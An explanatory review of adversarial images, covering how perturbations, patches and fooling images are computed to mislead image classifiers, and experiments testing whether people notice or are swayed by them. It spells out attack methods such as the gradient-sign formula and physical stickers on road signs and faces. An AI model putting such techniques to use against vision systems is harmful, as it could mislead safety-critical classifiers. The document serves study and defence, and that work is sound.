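# Whether people recognise adversarial images as deceptive, and whether machine vision can do the same

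## Being fooled, noticing a manipulation and doubting one's own judgement

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs could defeat spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, the layered learning systems behind modern image recognition.

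Adversarial images attracted attention because people seemed immune to them. An alteration that a human viewer missed or disregarded could make a network mislabel a photograph it had previously labelled correctly. But a viewer's correct label does not show whether they noticed that someone had altered the picture, or whether they would know when their own judgement was wrong. The same questions apply to a classifier, which might in principle flag an image as suspicious even when it cannot label it correctly.

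### Making an adversarial example

In the standard illustration of an adversarial image, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph "panda", then "gibbon" once a faint pattern is added. The picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy computed the pattern in a single step.

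To the network, the photograph is a long list of numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. From these it computes a score for every class it knows. Raising one pixel's red value slightly shifts all the scores slightly, and calculus gives the direction of each shift. An attacker who wants "gibbon" works out, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would help "gibbon", and then moves all of them at once by the same small amount ε:

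x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and t the wrong class that the attacker wants. L is the loss for t, which falls as the score for t rises, so the formula subtracts the step. An attacker who will accept any wrong class uses the loss for the correct class instead and adds the step. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the panda, and the model's top class happened to be "gibbon".

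The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any colour value may change under the usual limit, written L∞. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. The panda needed an ε of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Larger budgets fool the network more often but also make the change easier for a person to detect, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the single-step method as built for speed, and reports that many smaller steps within the same ε give better results.

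To explain why such a small change matters, Goodfellow and colleagues use a simplified case in which the score is a weighted sum of the colour values. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the effects of 150,528 tiny changes add up. Random noise of the same strength raises the score through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels. If the weights are of similar size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of n, which here is about 388. The computed pattern is therefore several hundred times more effective than noise that is no harder to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the argument to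 carry over. Other researchers give more importance to the idea that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but play no part in human vision.

### Patches, fooling images and unrestricted attacks

Some attackers don't try to hide the manipulation. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) put a small printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker works in any scene, so the attacker need not know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) explains that such a patch works partly because a classifier must give the whole image one label. A patch that scores extremely high for "toaster" therefore overrides everything else, whether or not it looks like a toaster to a person. NIST describes similar attacks that use printed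 eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition, or black and white stickers on road signs.

"Fooling images" are made without an original photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated images at random and kept those a network scored highest for some class. Within 50 generations, it produced images that looked nothing like handwriting but that a digit-reading network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, were harder to fool with static, though after 20,000 generations static images still received at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. Regular, repeating patterns fooled these networks much more effectively. A viewer who hears the label can sometimes see a resemblance (one "baseball" has red stitching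 on white) without taking the image for the object itself. Unlike the panda, these images have no correct label among those available, so the only good answer is to refuse to give one.

Unrestricted attacks start from a real photograph but don't limit how much the pixels may change. The attacker might recolour a wall, change an object's texture, or have an image generator redraw the scene. Without the usual limit, ε, success needs another definition, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) proposes three conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original. The model must label the original correctly and the altered image incorrectly. People must also rate the altered image as no more "modified" than original images, within a small tolerance.

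Attacks often fail that last condition. Fazlija and colleagues tested six of them on 346 people, and none produced imperceptible images. Bhattad and colleagues (2019) had earlier reported more favourable results in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, where viewers preferred the recoloured image in roughly 44 to 48% of choices and 50% would mean no preference. The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, since people can like a picture and still think someone has edited it.

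### The label and the suspicion

A response can contain the right or wrong label, with or without any suspicion, which gives four possible outcomes. In the illustrative examples below, the "detector" is an extra component that scores how suspicious an input is.

| | No suspicion raised | Suspicion raised |
|---|---|---|
| **Right label** | *Person:* names the altered panda and notices nothing. *Classifier:* outputs "panda" and no flag. | *Person:* reads a stickered stop sign correctly and wonders who put the stickers there. *Classifier:* outputs "stop sign" while a detector flags the image. |
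| **Wrong label** | *Person:* takes a briefly flashed, altered dog for a cat and thinks no more of it. *Classifier:* outputs "gibbon" and no flag. | *Person:* says "cat" but adds that the picture looked tampered with. *Classifier:* outputs "gibbon" while a detector flags the image for a human to check. |

The usual claim that people are not fooled by adversarial images is about whether they identify the image correctly (the rows of this table), not whether they notice the manipulation (the columns). Someone who names the panda but notices nothing wrong has withstood the attack without recognising it, and would have no reason to warn anybody.

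"Suspicion" can also mean several things. **Manipulation detection** is correctly saying that an image has been altered. **Recognising deception** is judging that someone altered it in order to mislead. Suspicion can also be doubt about one's own answer, which is useful only if it tends to occur when the answer is wrong. Psychologists call that tendency **metacognitive sensitivity**.

People can notice a change in an image without suspecting that someone made it to deceive. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that places a printed sticker on the camera itself, leaving a visible overlay on every frame. The attack's designers expected that a person who was not looking for the pattern would miss it or, more likely, mistake it for dust, but they did not test this on viewers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both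 human and machine perception*, likewise describe casual observers as treating adversarial perturbations as irrelevant noise, if they notice them at all.

People can also realise that a picture is meant to deceive without noticing anything odd in it. NIST recounts the case of a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service as part of an unemployment fraud. An investigator who found one bank account behind a string of such applications could infer the deception from that alone, yet might do no better than chance at telling disguised faces from undisguised ones.

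Doubt can be well placed even when nothing has been tampered with and nobody is trying to deceive. A birdwatcher looking at distant gulls in fog may be sure of the ones she gets right and hesitant about the ones she gets wrong. A commercial phishing detector described by NIST shows that doubt and tampering can also be only loosely linked in a machine. The detector sends web pages it is uncertain about to security analysts. Researchers who went through 4,600 of these pages identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%, so the detector's uncertainty brought those pages to an analyst's attention without identifying them as attacks.

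### Measuring whether someone can spot an alteration

Suppose an experimenter mixes altered and unaltered photographs and asks of each one, "has this been altered?" The hit rate, H, is the share of altered images that the observer calls altered. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unaltered images that the observer calls altered. Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out in detail, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity and a measure of bias:

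d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The theory assumes that each image gives the observer an impression of how altered it looks, and that the observer says "altered" when this impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from altered and unaltered images, in units of the impressions' spread. When d′ is 0, the observer cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is negative when the observer says "altered" readily and positive when the observer is reluctant to say it.

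Here are three invented observers, each of whom has seen 100 altered and 100 unaltered images:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 98 | 50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Carl | 84 | 70 | 0.47 | −0.76 |

Ben catches the most altered images, and Ana and Carl tie for second. But Ben is hardly more sensitive than Ana. He catches more mainly because he says "altered" more readily. Carl matches Ana mostly because he calls nearly everything altered.

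Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same complaint about research on people who watch for rare events, where a falling hit rate can mean worse perception or only a stricter threshold for reporting. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and that finding has led to remedies that would not work if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, notes that expectation and reward can also move the threshold. An experiment on adversarial images that warns people about tampering may therefore change how readily they report it without making them any better at seeing it.

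The formula for d′ separates sensitivity from bias only if people's impressions of both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal spread, which a plain yes/no task cannot test. Some experimenters avoid the need for a yes/no threshold by showing an altered and an unaltered image together and asking which is which. The percentage correct then measures sensitivity directly, if people do not favour one position. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 92% correct on such a task.

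### Measuring whether someone knows when they are wrong

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish type 1 judgements, which are about the world, from type 2 judgements, which are about one's own accuracy. Deciding whether a picture has been altered is a type 1 judgement, and deciding whether one's own answer is right is type 2. They apply the vocabulary of signal detection to type 2 judgements as well, so high confidence in a correct answer is a type 2 hit and high confidence in an incorrect one is a type 2 false alarm.

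Two more invented people, Dora and Emil, each look at 100 altered photographs, notice that every one has been altered, and name the object correctly in 80. Dora is highly confident about 72 of her 80 right answers and 4 of her 20 wrong ones, so her type 2 rates are 0.90 and 0.20. Emil is highly confident about 72 of his right answers and 18 of his wrong ones, so his rates are both 0.90. They are equally good at spotting alterations and naming objects, but only Dora's doubts help show which answers are likely to be wrong.

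Fleming and Lau explain that putting the type 2 rates straight into the formula for d′ gives a result that shifts with a person's general level of confidence, because the inner signals on correct and incorrect trials do not follow bell curves of equal spread. The measure they favour, meta-d′, is the type 1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person actually gave. An ideal observer here is one who loses no information between deciding and rating confidence. If meta-d′ equals d′, the person's confidence uses all the evidence that went into the decision. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, 30% of that evidence was lost between the decision and the rating. Someone who is guessing should have a meta-d′ of zero, because they cannot tell which of their guesses are correct.

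Rahnev tested 17 measures of metacognition, including meta-d′, on six large datasets. All of them fell when he artificially corrupted the confidence ratings, so they are valid measures. But many depended strongly on how well people did the underlying task, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people were tested again. A lower meta-d′ for adversarial images than for clean ones may therefore only mean that the adversarial images are harder to label. Most of the measures also require a choice between two answers, so they can't be used when people name images freely.

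Detecting alterations is a type 1 task, and whether people can judge their own accuracy at it is a type 2 question. Someone who is bad at spotting doctored images may know this or may be sure of every verdict.

### Why an ordinary classifier raises no doubt

A standard classifier divides 100% of probability among a fixed list of classes and outputs the most probable one. The list has no entry for "altered" or "not any of these", so the classifier assigns even television static to one of the listed classes.

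Engineers call the winning share the model's confidence, and it resembles a type 2 judgement. On everyday photographs it may well carry some information about accuracy. But an attack alters the numbers used to calculate confidence, so the pattern that puts "gibbon" first can also raise its share to nearly 100%. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its correct answers could have scored only slightly higher.

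They then trained the same kind of network on altered digits with the correct labels attached, a method called adversarial training. The error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. These were small networks by today's standards, but the result shows that a classifier can get better at labelling altered images and still be highly confident when it is wrong.

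This does not apply to every vision system. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, which takes images and answers in ordinary language, as a first screen for visible tampering. It consistently flagged the images from four of their six attacks. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can be given an extra one for fooling images, and Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit-reading network this way. The network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but an evolutionary algorithm then produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

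## Experiments on whether adversarial changes alter what people see

The belief that adversarial images fool machines but do not affect people began as an assumption, and researchers started to test it carefully only around 2018. They asked people to label altered images or compare two of them. In the main tasks, they did not ask participants whether a picture had been altered, so the results show whether alterations fool or sway people but give no direct evidence on whether people notice them.

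### Labelling a picture after a brief glimpse

An attacker normally computes an adversarial change from a network's internal numbers, which nobody can do with a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer instead. A change that fools one network often fools others the attacker has never examined, especially if it is optimised against many networks at once. They used ten networks and gave each a filter that blurs the outer parts of the image roughly as the eye does, so that the changes would not depend on detail people cannot see.

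Thirty-eight people then sorted pictures into one of two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of random black and white patterns. The alterations were limited to ε = 32 out of 255, large enough for people to see them on the screen. The display time was kept short because people given more time make so few mistakes that a slight influence on their perception would not show up in their answers. At 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so the experimenter can see whether an alteration causes more.

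People might make more mistakes on altered pictures simply because the alteration degrades the image. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures in which they had turned the computed pattern upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern is just as strong, but it no longer lines up with the animal's ears or outline. On two networks that were not used to compute the patterns, the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels, while the upright ones succeeded 57 to 89% of the time. If degradation alone causes people's mistakes, both versions should cause equally many.

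People were less accurate with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Many participants did not show the effect, though. With pets, 22 of 35 did worse on upright patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed the same data as Experiment 1 of their own paper and estimated the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. Because the two papers share these data, they count as one piece of evidence on brief displays.

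Upright patterns may happen to cover exactly the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while flipped patterns miss them. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by giving 50 other people unlimited time with the cats and dogs. Their error rate was 13.5% with upright patterns and 8.9% with flipped ones, so hidden detail may explain part of the original effect. The result also qualifies Elsayed and colleagues' statement that their images generally do not fool people who have time to look. They based that statement largely on inspecting the images, plus an email survey of 13 people about one spider image.

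Another of their conditions rules out the explanation that the changes merely hid parts of the picture. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane that the experimenters had altered (with ε = 40) to make the networks label it "dog", and could answer only "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane would give them no reason to prefer "dog", yet in all three groups of pictures, people chose the class targeted by the alteration more than half the time. This is better evidence than the error rates that the patterns contain something dog-like to a human viewer, although participants could not answer "aeroplane".

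Elsayed and colleagues treated fast responses as a sign of confidence, but did not collect confidence ratings. With the aeroplanes, the bias towards the targeted class was significant among fast responses but not slow ones. When the correct class was available, people tended to respond more slowly to the altered pictures, though only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers interpret this to mean that a dog-like pattern makes people more confident when nothing competes with it, and less confident when it competes with a real cat.

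If so, the hesitation over an altered cat is a faint sign that people felt doubt when doubt was warranted. But it is weak evidence of metacognitive sensitivity, because response times averaged over a whole condition do not show whether people slowed down on the pictures they got wrong.

### Choosing between two versions of one picture

In their next experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and cut the budget to between 2 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions show the same object, such as an omelette or a vase, so any consistent preference has to come from the alterations.

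| Experiment | Participants | The two versions | Choices above 50% (95% interval, in points) | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 | One version is sharper |
| 3 | 396 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that pattern mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 | One version looks more distorted |
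| 4 | 389 | One object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards, say, "truck" | 5 to 7 | The question is odd, and people may interpret it differently |

Experiment 4 has the most convincing control. Participants answered both "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?" about the same kind of image pair. Someone who always picks the sharper or less damaged picture will agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, so they can score above 50% overall only if their choice depends on the question. For Experiment 3, a further test confirmed that the version pushed towards "cat" looked more distorted than its mirrored control, but perceived distortion did not explain people's choices.

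Eight of each participant's 104 trials had an obvious answer, such as a real dog beside a real cat, and the experimenters excluded people who failed them. They told participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also said that they would compare the answers with a machine's. Some participants may have tried to guess the machine's answer, which would affect what their scores mean. Zhou and Firestone set people that guessing task in a separate line of research.

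The bias grew with ε and was detectable, though very small, even at ε = 2. In Experiment 4, people's choices agreed with the direction of the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the images. For a choice between two pictures, sensitivity is d′ = √2 · z(P), where P is the proportion of choices in the expected direction, which gives about 0.07 for the people and 1.5 for the network. The network's bias was also only weakly correlated with people's from picture to picture, with correlations ranging from 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments.

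### Why nobody need have seen a cat in the vase

When people are asked which of two pictures is more cat-like, they have to pick one, because they can't answer "neither". If their picks agree more often than chance, the pictures do differ in how cat-like they look, but this doesn't show that anyone mistook either one for a picture of a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name the object in a single altered picture, participants made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

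A rate of 52% is also compatible with different experiences. The alteration might slightly bias every choice. Or a participant might see a real difference on 4 trials in 100 and choose at random on the other 96, which gives 4 + 48 = 52. In the second case, the participant is aware of the difference whenever it affects their choice.

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary of the work for general readers, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) favour an account closer to the first. They report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, and they cite other research in which people use perceptual signals "too weak for them to express confidence or awareness". On this account, a viewer sees a vase of flowers while some brain activity registers a hint of a cat.

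If they are right, an altered image can influence people who notice nothing odd about it, so warning them to look out for odd pictures would not help much. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could exploit this effect on a large scale, for instance to make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy, but they tested only physical categories such as cats and bottles.

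The experiments did not measure awareness. Someone who guessed on 96 trials out of 100 would be expected to report a general feeling of having guessed, but so might a cautious person who acted on faint impressions. A proper test would collect a confidence rating after every choice. If people chose in the expected direction more often than chance but were no more confident on those trials than on the others, the alteration would have influenced their choices without affecting their confidence. At ε = 2 such a test would need a very large number of trials, because even an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.07 could hardly tell its good choices from its bad ones. At ε = 16 the effect is larger, but people are also more likely to see the alteration itself.

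### Changes computed from robust networks

The patterns in these experiments came from ordinary networks and had modest effects on people. Patterns computed from robust networks, which have gone through adversarial training, affect people far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to 119 online participants. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and participants chose among nine categories such as dog, bird, frog and crab.

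The researchers limited how much an image could change, measuring the change with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This limit lets an attacker concentrate the alteration in a few places or spread it thinly. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, they allowed changes of up to 30 in most of the work. Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart. A change of 30 spread evenly would move each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Random noise of that strength does not stop people from recognising objects.

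At this budget, patterns from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With patterns from a robust network, about 90% of responses no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. As a baseline, Gaziv and colleagues also blended in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, which had no effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it was not caused by brief viewing. People typically needed about twice as large a change as the network did for the same disruption.

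Adversarial training probably explains the difference. It teaches a network to ignore many of the faint patterns that people ignore. To change such a network's label from "dog" to "bird", the attack has to add something that resembles a bird, and people can see the resemblance too.

This makes it harder to say who is fooled. Elsayed and colleagues noted that changing a picture enough may replace the object in it, in which case a viewer who gives the new label is right. They argued that this had not happened with their own images, because people with unlimited time still saw the original object. That argument is harder to make for the images used by Gaziv and colleagues, since 800 milliseconds of viewing hardly reduced the effect. A participant who answers "bird" is wrong about the original photograph but may be right about the altered image. That participant may also have thought the picture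 looked very strange, but the task gave them no way to report it.

### People and networks on the same attacked images

The question of who is right affects how researchers score robustness. The standard test, CIFAR-10, has 10,000 tiny test pictures in ten classes. Attacks are usually allowed to change each colour value in a pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still labels correctly under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71%, then a record, and examined the 2,629 attacked pictures it mislabelled.

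Three members of the research team labelled these pictures and marked each answer as high or low confidence, then did the same for the unattacked versions. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all of the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which puts human accuracy at 90.46% for the whole set. GPT-4 scored 85.31% on the same labelling task.

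The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as "invalid", meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers (GPT-4 included) identified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, around 280, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest were unclear rather than deceptive. High-confidence answers were usually correct, but people and the network both made confident mistakes on some of the deceptive pictures.

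Networks have improved only a little since. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% with a different type of network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 networks tested at this budget, and the best of them reached 75.28%. That network has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues', with an addition from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small fluctuations in the network's internal features. Its score is about 15 percentage points below the human estimate.

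That gap is not a like-for-like comparison, because each network faces an attack computed specifically against it, whereas the people saw pictures computed to fool a network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their figure does not show how people would do under an attack aimed at people. Assuming a perfect score on the other 7,371 pictures also inflates the human estimate. However, the attack did not cause all the human errors, since some of the 2,629 pictures were already hard. The labellers' accuracy was only about 25 percentage points higher on the unattacked versions, so they would have missed more than one in ten of these pictures anyway, and the attack accounts for roughly two thirds of the shortfall between 90.46% and a perfect score. The sample was also very small, with three labellers, all from the research team, who knew what the pictures were for.

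Even so, 100% seems like the wrong target on this benchmark, because a network that copied human vision exactly would lose marks for calling a picture a deer when most people also see a deer.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think that talk of adversarial examples for humans has gone too far. Hard or ambiguous pictures and visual illusions cause people to make mistakes, but each depends on a special kind of picture, whereas an attacker can make a network give any photograph any label. In their example, a standard network labels a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" after a change of at most 0.01 on a 0 to 1 scale. Their crocodile conjecture is that no change of that size will make people see a crocodile.

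They also describe a test that could prove them wrong. People would look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the change kept within an L∞ limit of 0.01. They do not say how many "crocodile" answers would be enough. A limit of 0.01 is about two and a half steps out of 255, so each colour value in an ordinary 8-bit picture could change by at most two steps.

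| Experiment | Largest change | Viewing | Main effect | Why the conjecture stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | L∞ 32/255 | 63 to 71 ms | More errors between related classes | Twelve times the limit, and too brief |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiment 4 | L∞ 2/255 at the lowest setting | Unlimited | 52% of choices in the expected direction | People compared pictures and did not relabel them |
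| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 of 30 | 200 ms | 60% chose the target category | Nearly eight times the limit |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | L∞ 8/255 | Not rushed | Most labellers deceived by about 280 of 10,000 pictures | Three times the limit, and only some pictures |

Gaziv and colleagues used a different norm, L2, so comparing their results requires a conversion. Their pictures have 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 0.01 gives an L2 size of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Their strongest results came at an L2 size of 30.

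Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the brief-display experiment shows that alterations of intermediate size are more than arbitrary noise to people. They object to calling this human vulnerability to adversarial examples, because participants were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, the two classes were always similar, and the pictures were large enough to extend well outside the centre of vision.

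The result at ε = 2 is the closest to a real test of the conjecture. The change was within the limit, viewing time was unlimited, and the targets could be as unrelated to the photograph as a cat is to an omelette. People showed a two-point preference between pictures they could still name. On present evidence, then, the conjecture holds for changes of the size it specifies. Wichmann and Geirhos's broader slogan, that humans don't suffer from adversarial examples, depends heavily on that size. The CIFAR-10 benchmark allows changes three times as large, and some of those do deceive people.

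Their argument for the conjecture is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change cannot alter an object's outline. In a fifth experiment, which fits this reasoning, Veerabadran and colleagues computed alterations from two types of network, one of which relies somewhat more on shape. They asked 396 people which of the two altered pictures looked more like the target. People chose the picture from the shape-reliant type 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people were slightly more likely to choose a picture when its alteration contained more edges.

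Gaziv and colleagues, however, regard their results as lower bounds, because the networks they used to search for alterations only approximate human vision, and a closer approximation might reveal smaller changes that alter what people see. The natural next experiment would be to compute the crocodile pattern from the best such network, limit it to two steps out of 255, and run the test that Wichmann and Geirhos describe.

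## Experiments in which people guess the machine's wrong answer

In another group of experiments, people knew from the start that a machine had mislabelled the pictures, and had to guess the labels it had given. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, call this a "machine-theory-of-mind" task, after the psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes. They told online participants about a machine that identifies pictures but sometimes "gives surprising answers", and said they had collected the pictures that led to those answers.

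The experiments tested a remark by Nguyen and colleagues that fooling images can be "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". If that were true of the images in general, people should do no better than chance at guessing the machine's labels.

### The guessing task

The first experiment used 48 fooling images with regular patterns, which AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, had labelled as familiar objects. For each image, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. For a round golden blob, for example, the choices might be "bagel", AlexNet's label, and "pinwheel". Participants chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They tended to prefer the random label for only 3 of the 48 images.

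Someone could do well on this task just by noticing that the blob and a bagel are both golden. In the second experiment, Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". In Experiment 3a, they put all 48 labels on the screen at once. Experiment 3b used the same images and labels but asked participants "What is this?" without asking them to think about a machine.

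The remaining experiments covered other attacks:

- **Television static.** Participants saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and picked the best match from eight images of coloured static.
- **Perturbed digits.** Participants saw a handwritten digit with up to 14% of its pixels altered and guessed which other digit the network had reported.
- **Corner patches.** A noisy patch covering about 2% of a photograph made a network label a daisy "jaguar", for instance. Participants chose between the network's label and a random one.
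- **3D objects.** Participants made the same kind of choice about computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill".

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the published data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

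| Experiment | Images | Options | People above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patterned fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | Same | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a | Same | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b | Same, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | Television static | 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
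| 5 | Perturbed digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | Corner patches | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

### Counting people and counting answers

In Experiment 3a, someone who picks labels at random will match the machine on one image out of 48, on average. A participant with two matches and 46 mismatches therefore counts as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants were blindfolded, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so about 45% (26 + 18.5) would be counted as above chance. The figure for the real participants was much higher, at 88%, but none of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half of the images.

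The share of people who score above chance shows how widespread a tendency is, and mean agreement shows how strong it is. Firestone defended the first measure when he reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, which published his comments with their replies. To refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, he argued, it is enough to show that 95% of dieters lost some weight, however little. That is a fair answer to the claim that the images are totally unrecognisable. But the mean is more useful for judging how well people can predict a machine's mistakes, and with 48 labels to choose from, people chose a different label from the machine's nine times out of ten.

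A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applies a stricter test, counting only participants whose own scores were statistically distinguishable from chance. In Experiment 1, 81% of participants qualified, compared with 47% in Experiment 3a and 31% in Experiment 2. Only 8% qualified for television static, but that figure is too harsh because each participant had only eight trials and needed five matches to qualify.

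The post's other criticisms are stronger. Participants answered "8" to the perturbed digits far more often than anything else, which suggests that many were not working out each alteration separately. In the static experiment, the same eight images appeared on every trial, so participants could rule out the ones they had already used. Accuracy rose from trial to trial, which Zhou and Firestone interpret as a benefit of practice. But the post's trend line starts at just under 25% on the first trial, about twice the chance level, so ruling out used images cannot explain the whole result.

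### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues analysed the 48 images in Experiment 3b individually and found that agreement with the machine was at or below chance for 21 of them. Most people chose the machine's label for only one image, which was labelled "chainlink fence" and looks like one. On average, the machine's label was the tenth most popular answer, compared with about 24th if people had answered at random.

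Dujmović and colleagues think participants were making educated guesses based on a feature such as colour or curvature, which rules out most of the labels but does not single out one. They ran five experiments, each with about 200 people, to test this and to see how far agreement depends on the choice of materials.

In the first experiment, participants saw ten of the original images with four labels each. When the three other labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time (chance was 25%). When the experimenters chose other labels that also suited the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For instance, the network labels one image, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had assigned its label with over 99% confidence when all 1,000 classes were available.

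The second experiment varied the images. A separate group of 100 people looked at five fooling images for each class and picked the ones that looked most and least like that class. The network was equally confident about both sets, but participants agreed with its labels well above chance for the closest matches and below chance for the poorest. For "tile roof", switching to a different image cut agreement from 75% to about 17%.

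The third experiment used fooling images made for a digit-reading network and gave people ten options. People chose the network's answer 13.5% of the time for patterned images and 10.4% of the time for images that looked like static, where chance was 10%.

For the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by starting from random pixels and adjusting them in many small steps until a network was over 99% confident of the target class. Participants saw three of these images and had to pick the one containing, say, a robin. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better than chance on any individual image.

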